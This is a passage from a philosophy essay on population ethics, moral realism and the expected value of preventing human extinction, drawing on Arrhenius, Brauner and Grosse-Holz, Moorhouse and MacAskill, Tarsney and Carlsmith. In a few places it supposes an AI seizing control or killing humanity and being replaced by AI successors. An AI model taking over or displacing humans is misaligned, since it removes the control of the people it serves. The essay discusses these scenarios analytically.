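Population ethics gives a more specific reason to doubt that further thought will lead to agreement. Budolfson and Spears (2022) note in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal arguments have proved that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion requires rejecting something else.

A simple version of the proof compares three populations:

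- **A** has 1,000 people with a welfare of 100.
- **B** has the same 1,000 people with a welfare of 101, and another 999,000 with a welfare of 1.
- **Z** has a million people with a welfare of 2.

B seems better than A, since everyone in A is better off in B, and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than B, since it has the same number of people, more total welfare (2 million instead of 1.1 million) and no inequality. If Z is better than B and B is better than A, then Z is better than A. This is the Repugnant Conclusion, because Z is a huge population whose lives are barely worth living.

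We could escape by denying that B is better than A. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius therefore looked for weaker conditions that are harder to deny. One of his theorems shows that no axiology can satisfy all five of these conditions, roughly stated:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, then the first is better.
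2. If enough people go from barely good lives to excellent ones, this can make up for a slight loss to one other person.
3. A slight loss to the best-off person can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people almost to her level.
4. There is some number of people with bad lives whom it would be no better to add than any number of people with lives worth living.
5. Adding enough people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding certain terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

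The total view breaks the fifth condition, because enough lives barely worth living can outweigh anything. On another view, a life makes an outcome better only if its welfare is above some critical level, such as 3, and makes it worse if its welfare is below that. This view breaks the fourth condition, because enough lives with welfare 2 would be worse than a few miserable ones.

The choice between these views can change the verdict on extinction. If future people would all have a welfare of 2, extinction would be a loss on the total view but an improvement on the critical-level view. At a welfare of 50, it would be a loss on both. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics?* similarly raises the possibility that rival axiologies all recommend the same climate policy. Agreement about extinction, though, is less likely to extend to person-affecting views, on which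 the lost lives may not count at all.

### Do the theorems support anti-realism?

The theorems show that certain principles for comparing populations can't all be true, but not that there are no facts about which populations are better. Mathematicians once found it obvious that every property defines a set. When Bertrand Russell showed that this leads to a contradiction, most of them gave up the principle and went on studying sets.

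Anti-realists can make a better argument from the theorems by asking how we know what is good or bad. Realists such as Parfit rely on intuition. If five conditions seem almost undeniable and at least one is false, then even strong intuitions are not very reliable in this area. Anti-realists can also explain the conflict simply, by saying that our attitudes developed piecemeal, mostly in response to small groups of people, and that nothing ensured they would be consistent when applied to billions.

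However, the theorems also constrain anti-realists, since an expressivist who wants a consistent ranking of outcomes has to give up one of the conditions too. Two realists who give up different conditions can't both be right, but two expressivists can do so without either having missed a fact.

Philosophers choose differently. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek list John Broome, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer among those who think a satisfactory theory might allow the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit kept looking for a theory that avoided it, which he called Theory X. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that his last papers contain principles that together meet all the requirements he had set. His requirements differ from Arrhenius's five conditions, so their claim does not contradict the theorem.

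Late in his career, Parfit suggested that outcomes with different numbers of people may be only imprecisely comparable, an idea that could let a realist accept that some comparisons have no exact answer. Suppose everyone in one outcome has a welfare of 100, and another outcome has twice as many people, each with a welfare of 75. The second contains more welfare, but each person in the first is better off. If Parfit is right, there might be no fact about whether a short, very happy future is better than a longer, less happy one, even though both are in fact better than a future of endless torture.

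### Would ideal reasoners agree?

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, proposes a test for whether a view deserves to be called realism. The test involves hypothetical people with a talent for philosophy who have every relevant fact and can reflect for as long as they like in ideal conditions. They can also consult a superintelligent adviser and run experiments to find out how their upbringing has affected their views. If "One Compelling Axiology", as Gloor calls it, exists, these people would agree that the question of which outcomes are best is clear enough to answer, and would give largely the same answer. He doubts that they would.

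The usual objection is that something can be true even if nobody could find it out. There was an exact number of dinosaurs alive at noon on some day seventy million years ago, but we could never work it out by reflection. Gloor asks what it would mean for a moral claim to be true if everyone could be wrong about it even in ideal conditions. We know what it would have taken to count the dinosaurs, but it is much less clear what ideal reasoners would be missing if they all concluded that a peaceful extinction was neutral when it was in fact terrible.

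A realist might answer that if we can know that agony is bad, we understand what it is for something to be bad, and there may be harder truths of the same kind that we can't discover. This is a reasonable answer for anyone who accepts Parfit's argument about agony. It also shows that Gloor's test is stricter than the usual definition of realism, which doesn't require moral truths to be discoverable.

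Agreement would not prove realism either. Gloor recognises that ideal reasoners might agree only because they happened to share the same values, and that the result could depend on what we count as ideal conditions. If the reasoners were all human, natural selection would be an obvious explanation for their agreement that humanity should survive. It would be more impressive if intelligent creatures with a very different evolutionary history agreed with them. (Whether our actual descendants will agree with us is another matter, since they may not reflect in anything like ideal conditions.)

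Gloor's test therefore works better as evidence than as a definition. It would be some reason to think careful people were discovering something if they kept moving towards the same view of extinction from very different starting points, and some reason to think they weren't if they still disagreed after settling every question about the future.

### No fact, or less confidence?

Suppose two equally careful people count the same crowd, and one gets 412 and the other 430. Both should become less sure of their counts, but neither should conclude that the crowd has no size. Similarly, a realist who is 90% sure that extinction would be worse than survival might drop to 60% after talking to an equally thoughtful person who is only 30% sure. The remaining 40% goes to the possibility that extinction would be as good or better, which is just as much a claim about value. To become more confident that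 there is no fact, the realist needs an argument about why the two of them disagree, such as Mackie's.

How much disagreement should lower someone's confidence depends on who disagrees and why. Most people who read the basic version of the three-outcome question had probably never thought about the loss of future generations, and many people answered differently after a short reminder, so answers to the basic version are weak evidence against Parfit. The 86% among people devoted to reducing existential risk is not strong evidence for him either, since people who already agreed with him are more likely to take up that cause. A philosopher such as Crisp, who knows the arguments and still thinks extinction might be better, gives Parfit's supporters more reason to doubt their view than many survey participants would.

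Not everyone accepts that disagreement should make us less confident. Bourget and Chalmers report that 70% of philosophers think two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If that is right, someone could stay confident that extinction would be terrible without thinking Crisp irrational. But they would still need a reason to trust their own judgement over his about whether happiness can make up for torture, and it is hard to see what that reason would be.

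Anti-realists can have similar doubts. A subjectivist who wants humanity to survive may wonder whether she would still want it if she understood what torture is like, or knew how much of it the future will contain. She can be unsure what she would prefer on reflection without believing that anything has value independently of her preferences. How she or a realist should act while unsure is a separate question. Crisp says only that extinction might be good, and that we should therefore think much harder about it than we have.

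## By whose values should a future be judged if its people do not share ours?

We and our ancestors would find many of each other's moral views disgusting. People a few thousand years from now may differ from us even more, and some may not be biological. Anyone who prefers a long future to extinction therefore has to decide whose values to judge that future by.

The people of a future are the ones who will live in it, but judging it by their values makes a good future too easy to arrange. If a government designs its citizens to be content with whatever they have, their world is nearly perfect by their own standards, however little it contains. Similarly, the people who took the indifference pill did not object to extinction. Using the values we happen to hold today has a different drawback, because it assumes that we have nothing left to learn about what is good.

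### Our own values, after reflection

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge the future by our reflected preferences, and they let each person decide what reflection involves. One person might want a better brain and a million years of philosophical discussion, while another might want to keep her present moral intuitions and only learn more facts, for instance about consciousness.

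A realist can accept this standard as a guide if she thinks reflection tends to bring people closer to the moral facts. An idealising subjectivist thinks nothing else makes a future good or bad. In both cases the standard depends on whose reflection is used, so two people whose reflection would lead to different values can judge the same future differently. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that their argument should be less convincing to people with very unusual values.

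For most of the argument, they also assume that, on reflection, we would accept something like the total view. So they try to evaluate the futures where humans or their descendants settle space, since nearly all the people who might ever live would live in those futures.

They begin by imagining today's world spread across other planets. Whether that future is good depends on how we weigh people against animals. In their model, its expected value is positive if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, because the suffering of wild animals then outweighs the happiness of people. Changing several other inputs, which they call low-confidence, could also flip the sign. So they look instead at what future agents will want.

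### Parallel, orthogonal or opposed

The preferences that matter most here are other-regarding, meaning that people hold them even when the outcome doesn't affect them. A soldier who wants the enemy dead so that his side can take their land has a self-regarding preference. If he hates them and would want them dead even with nothing to gain, his preference is other-regarding.

Future agents' preferences are parallel to ours if they want exactly what we would want on reflection, and anti-parallel if they see value exactly where we see disvalue. Their preferences are orthogonal to ours if they value things we regard as neutral and are neutral about the things we value. The standard example of orthogonal preferences is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as it can and is neutral about flourishing life.

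Brauner and Grosse-Holz then reason like this:

1. Future agents will have powerful tools for shaping the world to suit their preferences.
2. If they care about moral reflection, they will be better placed for it than we are, with more intelligence, knowledge and time. Their preferences will then probably overlap with our reflected ones.
3. If they don't care about it, or if values drift or an AI takes control, their preferences will probably be orthogonal to ours. There are vastly many possible preferences, and very few of them are the exact opposite of ours.
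4. So future agents will probably spend far more on what we would value than on what we would hate.
5. So the future has positive expected value.

The argument doesn't require most futures to be good. Suppose a parallel future has a 30% probability and is worth 100, while an anti-parallel one has a 1% probability and is worth −100. The remaining 69% covers orthogonal futures, which contain nothing we care about. If those are worth 0, the expected value is 29.

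### The harm that indifferent agents do

If orthogonal futures are worth −42 instead of nothing, the expected value in this example falls to about zero. The fourth step is therefore not enough to support the fifth, because agents can do enormous harm without wanting to. People built factory farms for meat, and few of them wanted animals to suffer. Slave owners wanted wealth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give both examples themselves.

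Future agents might create sentient beings as tools. They could spread insects to other planets to make those planets habitable, or run simulated minds for scientific experiments and entertainment. These beings could greatly outnumber their owners, and if the owners were indifferent to them, the value of the future would depend mostly on how the beings happened to feel.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are cautiously optimistic about the welfare of sentient tools. Natural selection may have made pain stronger than pleasure, because a single injury can reduce an animal's number of offspring more than any single meal can increase it. People who design minds don't have to copy that feature. Even owners who cared only slightly about their tools' welfare would give them decent lives if doing so took little effort.

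They also expect some agents to create minds specifically to be happy. Such minds could produce much more happiness from the same resources than a working mind produces suffering by accident. In a human being, only about a fifth of the body's energy goes to the brain, and only part of that supports conscious experience. The happiness created deliberately might therefore outweigh the suffering caused by carelessness, even if far fewer resources went into it.

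Even slight concern for others' welfare might do a lot of good in the future, but the history of farming gives some reason for doubt. Most people around the world say they care about the welfare of farm animals, yet meat consumption per head has been rising for more than fifty years. Slight concern has achieved little here because acting on it requires some sacrifice. If suffering made digital workers more productive, future owners would be similarly tempted to ignore it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most welfare-based views, though not on an overwhelming majority of them.

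### Leaving the decision to them

We might try to avoid the problem by letting our descendants decide. If they found that settling space would do more harm than good, they could stay on Earth, whereas extinction would remove the choice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping this choice open.

They show its limits with some invented figures. Suppose we are unsure whether reflection would lead us to care mainly about preventing suffering, or to a balanced view that also values creating happiness. We are also unsure whether the agents who control the future will be indifferent or good. Settling space is then worth:

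| What we would think on reflection | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good agents who realised that preventing suffering matters most would stay at home, which changes the −10 to zero and raises the average to −1.25. The option to stay is therefore worth 2.5. The −100 remains because indifferent agents would go anyway.

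In a fuller model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed a 90% chance that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, and estimated the option value at 0.07. If we treat that range as a normal distribution centred on zero, descendants who always stopped when they should would add about 0.22, roughly three times as much. To use the option, our descendants would need good values and a good understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to coordinate well enough that no group left on its own, and resist the economic pressure to expand. Descendants with all those qualities would probably settle space fairly humanely anyway.

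The option is worth more to people who are less sure of their own values. Someone who expects reflection to leave her values unchanged can gain from it only if her descendants know the facts better than she does.

### Same yardstick, different verdict

Someone can accept reflected preferences as the standard and still deny that the total view would survive reflection. The total view implies that a world of very happy people is worse than a world with a larger number of people who only suffer, if the second world also contains enough lives barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A critic who can't accept this conclusion may decide, as Crisp suggested about the hour of torture, that some suffering is too intense for any amount of happiness to outweigh.

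This critic would see a civilisation spread over many planets as a milder version of the second world. Most of its people might be happy, but with so many lives, agony would almost certainly dominate some of them. Even if kind and thoughtful agents ran the whole future, with exactly the values that most people alive today would reach on reflection, she could still think it worse than an empty universe.

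She also has a reason not to defer to those agents. Species and cultures that favour spreading life are the most likely to exist in a million years. Street's worry about where our values came from therefore applies to our descendants' values too, and a million years of extra reflection might not remove it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that even people who mainly want to reduce suffering have a reason to favour human survival, because the universe may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. They guess that there is a 20% chance of this, and that altruistic agents would then spend a quarter of their resources on relieving it. They also guess that altruistic agents will control forty times as many resources as agents who want the opposite. On these figures, human survival reduces suffering, since about 2.5% of the two groups' combined resources would go towards creating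 suffering and, on average, just under 5% towards relieving it.

The critic can accept every figure except the ratio of forty to one. Some of the altruists may see spreading life as a way of helping, but on her view it could increase suffering. If the ratio is ten to one, about 10% of the resources create suffering and 4.5% relieve it, which reverses the result. The two amounts are equal at twenty-one to one. Nobody has evidence to show whether the true ratio is above or below that.

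Another objection should also worry people who give happiness and suffering equal weight. A very valuable life may need several things at once, such as friendship, understanding and freedom as well as pleasure, and agents who aren't aiming at that combination will rarely produce it. But intense pain is enough by itself to make a life terrible, so careless agents can easily produce terrible lives. If value is complicated and disvalue is simple in this way, orthogonal futures will tend to be bad rather than neutral, and the argument from parallel preferences works only if they are not very bad.

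None of this supports hastening extinction. Attempting it would be a violent betrayal of everyone else and would discredit the cause of reducing suffering. The critic can work on preventing the worst futures instead of ensuring that there is a future at all.

### Would people who reflected agree?

Much of the optimism about future agents comes from the second step, which assumes that their reflection will lead roughly where ours would. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, have examined that assumption in detail, starting from a claim about how hard it is to make the future go really well.

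In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. The best feasible future is about as good as the best 0.01% of futures that could happen. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, with no war and very little suffering. Even this world might miss most of the value it could have had. Its inhabitants might own digital minds that deserve better, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. They might also have the wrong theory of what makes a life go well and never notice, because everyone they talk to is content.

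If great futures are this rare, we are unlikely to get one unless people aim at it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the same two authors ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and be strongly motivated to bring such a future about. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. The people must be motivated to pursue whatever turns out to be best. A woman who fights poverty doesn't have this motivation if she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else mattered more.

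Today's agreement on the value of health and wealth is weak evidence that our values will converge, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want can both support a new hospital. But with advanced technology, the hedonist may want to build minds that feel undifferentiated bliss and have hardly any desires, which the other would consider a waste. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.

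Where longer reflection would lead people depends partly on metaethics. If moral realism is true, careful people may well end up with the same moral beliefs. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the truth to seem alien to most of us, so there could be a wide gap between what it requires and what people want. Some philosophers, called internalists, think that believing an act to be wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation not to do it. If they are right, people who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid learning the truth, just as many of us already avoid lectures about how much we ought to give to charity. Externalists think that someone can hold a moral belief and not be moved by it at all. If they are right, people may learn the truth and ignore it, as many of us do after hearing such a lecture.

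Better advisers might not help. Even if a superintelligent AI knew the right answer, it might be unable to persuade us, much as we would struggle to explain to a Sumerian priest why online privacy matters. People could also ask instead for an adviser that helps them get what they already want.

If subjectivism is true, what is good depends on what each person wants or would want, so motivation is less of a problem and the main difficulty is agreement. Simple subjectivists can't expect agreement, because people's present preferences clearly differ. Idealising subjectivists can hope that people would want the same things after reflection, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think ethics has too many "free parameters" for this to be likely.

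Even if everyone became a classical utilitarian, they would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it best, and which of countless possible experiences, most of which no human has ever had, are the most pleasant. If no fact makes one experience better than another, it would be a remarkable coincidence for people to settle on the same one. People can also reflect in different ways, because they must decide how much to trust their intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far they are willing to move from their initial views. A single correct way of reflecting would solve this, but a subjectivist has little reason to believe that one exists.

 

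Readers who dislike these labels can ask instead whether humans, aliens and AIs would all reach the same views after reflecting in good conditions. The realist half of the argument is less secure because it depends on the moral truth being far from what we want. If the truth is close to what most people already want, learning it would not require much sacrifice.

### How good will the future be?

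People whose values don't converge can still trade. A minority who care about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well. Trade works best when the two sides want different things, and worst when each wants every galaxy for its own exact purpose. Threats could also undo the gains from trade. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract payment from people who do, and carrying out even a few such threats might destroy much of the value of the future.

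Overall, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if we survive, at 5% to 10% of the value of the best feasible one. He had earlier put it below 1%. Both figures are personal judgements rather than the output of a model. *No Easy Eutopia* does contain a simple model, in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each between 0 and 1. With five factors that each average a half, the expected value is 1/32, or about 3%. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that such a product can never be negative, although we could easily create a future that is worse than nothing.

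In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse points out that a future only a tiny fraction as good as the best one could still be far better than our world, and that all the joy in it would be real.

### What if many futures are good enough?

The argument about convergence matters much less to someone who would be happy with a wide range of futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views "easygoing" and the alternatives "fussy". If someone would choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction, they value that utopia at more than 0.6 on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, and so consider it mostly great.

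Few people would give up a guaranteed ideal society that filled only the Milky Way for a one in 100,000 chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. But if value increases in proportion to the resources that people use well, refusing that gamble is a huge mistake. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so the guaranteed society would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible, and the gamble would be worth 200,000 times as much. People's unwillingness to take it is a reason to think that value has an upper limit.

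Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views with an upper limit on value are fussy too. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, what we add is such a small part of the total that its value still grows roughly in proportion to its size. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, whether the view is fussy depends largely on how it combines good and bad.

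Suppose that *n* units of good are worth *n*/(*n* + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and that the same formula gives the value lost to *n* units of bad. Take a civilisation with a trillion units, one in a thousand of them bad. If we value the good and the bad separately and then subtract, both values are close to 1, so the future is worth about 0.001. If we subtract the bad units from the good ones before applying the formula, the future is worth almost 1. Only the second method is easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has serious problems.

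A realist has to take those problems seriously, because an easygoing view could be false even if it is comfortable. But if a subjectivist would still be delighted with the common-sense utopia after reflection, no further fact makes it a disappointment, and she needn't mind that other people have reflected and reached different views. MacAskill expects that his reflected preferences would be closer to present common sense if there turned out to be no convergence. That weakens the subjectivist half of the argument, which depends on people being fussy when there is no convergence, the same situation in which he expects to be less fussy.

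### Is replacement by AI extinction?

Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as an outcome in which the human population falls to zero "and is not replaced with a morally valuable successor". On this definition, humanity would not go extinct if AIs killed everyone and then built a wonderful civilisation. The definition makes it easier to give extinction a value of zero, but it builds a moral judgement into a term that looks factual.

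If the last human died and machines lived on in constant bliss, without friendship, knowledge or choice, a hedonist would say that humanity had a valuable successor and was therefore not extinct. Someone who thinks bliss is worthless without those other goods would say that humanity was extinct. The two may agree on every fact about the machines. If moral realism is true, one of them may be making a moral mistake, but two anti-realists could disagree permanently about whether extinction had happened, with nothing left to discover. It is also unclear whether humanity would be extinct if an enormous, worthless AI civilisation contained a few valuable minds.

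It is simpler to count the death of the last human as extinction and then ask whether what follows makes up for it. Everyone can then agree on when extinction happens. This definition also keeps us from overlooking the killing, since the deaths of eight billion people would be terrible however good their successors were.

### For and against successors with other values

Moorhouse describes two attitudes to what should come after us. People with a "humanity forever" view think a great future would carry on our values in many particular ways. To them, a world run by AIs might seem empty, even if the AIs reflected deeply and did nothing we would find offensive. Others think a great future must be radically different from the present, perhaps even in who lives in it. His example is Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor". Both groups want to avoid an obvious catastrophe.

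The convergence argument can support the second group, although Moorhouse and MacAskill don't use it that way. If careful reflection leads almost any intelligent being to the same values, AIs could reach them as well as we could. If it doesn't, our descendants may not share our values either, particularly once they can redesign their minds. A preference for human successors makes most sense if reflection would lead humans, but not AIs, to the same values. Forethought considers this less likely than the other two possibilities, because what humans have in common is too general to single out one kind of future.

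But human descendants are a better bet than AIs if they share more of our values, even if they don't share all of them. An easygoing evaluator, who mainly wants people to be happy and free and cruelty to be rare, may find ordinary human sympathy specific enough. The argument also assumes that the AIs would reflect well and act on the result, and a carelessly trained system might do neither.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue against replacement by an AI with arbitrary goals. Such an AI would probably settle space and create many digital minds to do its work, and would have no reason to care how they felt. They think the preferences we would have after reflection probably depend on human culture and the structure of the human brain, though several readers of a draft expected that theirs would not.

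They argue that this should persuade even pessimists. Suppose Ana expects human settlement of space to create 40 units of value and 60 of disvalue, for a net of −20. An AI civilisation of the same size, with half as much value for each unit of disvalue, would create 25 and 75, for a net of −50. Ana should prefer human survival to replacement, although she thinks both are worse than an empty universe. But if the AI civilisation created only a third of those amounts, about 8 and 25, its net would be about −17, and she should prefer its future to ours. An AI that aimed only to make paperclips might create this little of either, since it would have no reason to spread wildlife or punish enemies.

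The two sides often have different AIs in mind. Someone who hopes for a worthy successor can agree that a paperclip maximiser would be a disaster. The two sides still disagree about an AI that meets every standard of wisdom and kindness but does not care about human customs, languages or descendants. The principle that equal goods deserve equal weight gives us no reason to object to such an AI. Loyalty of the kind Williams defended does give a reason, but only to people who have that loyalty.

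Moorhouse thinks there may be room for a compromise. People who want humanity to continue need only a small part of one galaxy, which would leave nearly everything else for the successors. Human extinction would rule out this compromise while giving most successors very little extra. The exception is a successor that wants every star for a single purpose, like the strict hedonistic utilitarian that could not leave us even the Milky Way.

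## How does objectivity change the expected value of reducing extinction risk?

A government can't wait for philosophers to agree before it decides how much to spend on asteroid defence. It needs an estimate of what the spending would achieve, and the usual one is an expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For a project that makes extinction less likely, this comes to

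Δ*p* × (*V*(survival) − *V*(extinction)),

where Δ*p* is the increase in the probability that humanity survives. Finding Δ*p* is a job for astronomers and engineers, and an expressivist can use their figure as readily as a realist. The difference in brackets is harder, because people disagree about where a number for the value of a future could come from.

### A million or two

Suppose survival could lead to either a modest future or a vast one with a million times as many lives, all equally good. Let extinction have a value of 0 and the modest future a value of 1. On the total view, the vast future is worth 1,000,000.

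Ruth gets her number by thinking about gambles. She is indifferent between the modest future for certain and a 50% chance of the vast one, with extinction otherwise. Half the value of the vast future is therefore 1, so the whole is worth 2. Someone who is indifferent at a chance of *p* values the vast future at 1/*p*, so to agree with the total view Ruth would have to be indifferent at a chance of one in a million.

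Now suppose that survival would bring the vast future, and that a project cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The project is worth 1,000 modest futures on the total view, but only 0.002 modest futures for Ruth. The first estimate is 500,000 times the second, even though both use the same probabilities and the same facts about who would live and how well.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) distinguishes two ways to understand such numbers. In the first, we know how valuable the outcomes are before we consider any gambles, for example from ethical theory, and then multiply those values by the probabilities. In the second, the numbers only summarise how someone ranks gambles, so there is no further question of how much Ruth "really" values the vast future. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly written with Moorhouse, defines value in the second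 way. It assumes that the ranking covers every pair of gambles and is consistent, for instance that it never places A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Realists and anti-realists can each accept either figure, the million or the two. An expressivist can be a total utilitarian and be willing to stake the modest future on a slightly better than one-in-a-million chance of the vast one. A realist can believe that value has an upper limit and that two is the objectively correct figure. Realists and anti-realists differ over whether Ruth could be wrong. A realist who accepts the total view thinks she undervalues the vast future by a factor of 500,000. A subjectivist can only ask whether her preference would survive reflection. It might not, since people have trouble imagining a million of anything, and Ruth may be picturing two futures that look much the same.

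### Must a realist be neutral about risk?

Even if the figure of a million is objective, the formula also assumes that a 0.1% chance of an outcome is worth exactly a thousandth as much as the outcome. This assumption is called risk neutrality, and a realist has to defend it separately. Ruth could agree that the vast future is a million times as good and still refuse to stake humanity on a coin toss.

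One defence of always picking the option with the highest expected value is that, over many independent choices, someone who does so will almost certainly end up ahead of someone who doesn't. A casino can rely on this, but humanity can't when it is betting on its own survival, because if it loses there won't be any more bets.

Another defence starts from axioms about rational preference. But Mogensen points out that these axioms require people to maximise expected utility, which we infer from their choices between gambles, and don't require utility to rise in proportion to moral value. Extensions of the standard axioms to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes even imply that utility has an upper and a lower limit. Total welfare has no limit, since there could always be more people, so a rational person could not then be risk neutral about it.

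Limits on utility also have odd effects. Mogensen considers an S-shaped utility function that is steepest around the value of an empty universe and flattens out in both directions. Someone with this function would avoid risks if the universe as a whole was going well and seek them if it was going badly. Her view of human survival could therefore depend on whether a great many aliens are suffering.

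Risk neutrality also has consequences that trouble even committed utilitarians. Tarsney quotes an estimate by Nick Bostrom that civilisation might support 10<sup>52</sup> human lives. If that has a 1% chance of being right, then cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point saves 10<sup>30</sup> lives in expectation. (Bostrom's own figure, 10<sup>20</sup>, is lower but leads to the same conclusion.) A risk-neutral donor should choose this tiny cut over saving a billion people for certain. Tarsney thinks a donor can rationally either take such a long shot or refuse it.

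His alternative begins with a very weak principle, that nobody should choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every amount of value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that amount, and a better chance for some amounts. By itself, this principle doesn't settle Ruth's coin toss, because the guaranteed modest future is more likely to reach a value of 1, while the gamble is more likely to reach a value of 2.

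But nobody knows how much value the rest of the universe contains. If it could be almost anything across an enormous range, adding value here raises the chance of passing any given total roughly in proportion to the amount we add. A 50% chance of adding a million would raise that chance about 500,000 times as much as adding 1 for certain, so the coin toss dominates. Tarsney shows that, with enough background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value always dominates, but that more uncertainty is needed when its advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Someone who accepts the million may therefore have to accept the coin toss but be free to refuse Bostrom's long shot. Ruth has no reason to change her mind if the two comes from her own ranking of gambles, because the argument depends on the million.

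Other philosophers allow more caution. Lara Buchak thinks that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. She suggests that treating a 50% chance of the better outcome as if it were one in six is close to the limit of what is reasonable. If Ruth is that cautious, her choice implies that she values the vast future at 6, not 2. To value it at a million and still be indifferent, she would have to treat a 50% chance as one in a million. Reasonable caution therefore explains very little of the gap between Ruth's valuation and that of the total view.

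Caution can still affect whether we want survival. In a model by Richard Pettigrew, survival gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of a very long and happy future, a 1 in 10 million chance of an equally long and miserable one, and otherwise something mediocre. Survival clearly has the higher expected value. But suppose we are moderately cautious, which the model represents by raising the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome to the power of 1.5. The happy future then gets a weight of only about 1 in 32 million and the miserable one about 1 in 6.7 million, so extinction ranks above survival.

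Mogensen replies that a cautious person can't avoid the risk of a terrible universe by letting humanity die out, because the universe may be terrible anyway. Animals would remain, a misaligned AI might take over, and we don't know how much happiness and suffering exists elsewhere. When he adds a crude estimate of that last uncertainty to Pettigrew's model, survival comes out better even if we raise the probabilities to the power of 21.

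There may also be no expected value to calculate. In some probability distributions, extreme outcomes are so likely that the sum used to calculate expected value never converges. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports such a distribution for the value of humanity's future. If so, people who add up value impartially and rely on expected value alone must conclude that no real option is better than another. Ruth could avoid this if her values have upper and lower limits, because the expected value of a bounded quantity always exists.

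### Betting on realism

Few people are certain of any metaethical view. Suppose someone is 10% confident that there are objective facts about value and 90% confident in nihilism. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argues that when we decide which theory to act on, we should consider both how probable each theory is and how much is at stake if it is true. If nihilism is true, no option is better than any other, so nothing is at stake and we can ignore nihilism however probable it is. On this approach, the person's doubts divide the expected values of an asteroid telescope and a hospital both by ten, so the choice between them stays the same.

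Some realists go further and think that nothing, or hardly anything, matters unless there are irreducible normative truths of the kind Parfit believed in. They therefore act as though such truths exist, even if they think it unlikely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this the realist's wager, and tests it with a thought experiment in which Martha, an angel who knows the truth about metaethics, offers you a deal. She will give you $100 if this kind of realism is true, but will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if it is false. Carlsmith thinks this is a terrible deal. By the wager's reasoning, however, someone who is 1% confident in realism and 99% confident in nihilism should accept it, because the expected gain is $1 if they count only what matters, and the burning would happen only if nothing mattered.

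He also describes a choice that shows how strongly someone believes in the wager. A red button saves one life if realism is true, and a blue button saves *N* lives if it is false. Suppose we are 10% confident in realism, 1% confident that things matter in a purely natural world, and 89% confident in nihilism. If saving lives has no value under nihilism, the buttons are equally good when *N* is 10, so we would be indifferent between a 10% chance of saving one life and a 90% chance of saving ten. If we think things matter ten times as much when they matter objectively, *N* rises to 100. Carlsmith himself would be indifferent at an *N* of less than 1.

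Objective value may not deserve extra weight. If we would be total utilitarians whether or not morality is objective, the simplest assumption is that one life matters equally in both cases. And if we gave priority to the grandest kind of value, the commands of a god might outrank secular moral realism. Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* parodies the wager on moral realism with an all-good square circle that will do infinite good if we pray to it.

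Carlsmith's deeper objection is that the wager leaves out nihilism. As Kahane also saw, nihilism does not require indifference. A nihilist can still want the children not to burn, and Carlsmith compares the wager to a court that will only hear witnesses who use the word "should". He imagines three tribes who guard similar temples. One believes that a god hovers undetectably over the temples, another believes that the god is the temples, and the third no longer believes in the god but loves the temples anyway. A sorcerer offers each of the first two tribes a few extra bricks if they let him burn all of the third tribe's temples. If the first two tribes count only how well they protect the god, they should accept.

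A defender of the wager could say that she doesn't think things matter more if realism is true, only that she has no idea how to work out what matters if it is false. This fairly describes some people, but it is hard to believe that they would have no idea what to do about Martha's deal. Carlsmith's reply means that someone who doubts objective value need not lower her estimate of the value of reducing extinction risk in proportion to her doubt. If she would want the asteroid deflected even if nihilism were true, she can count that wish as well.

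### Nihilism and missing numbers

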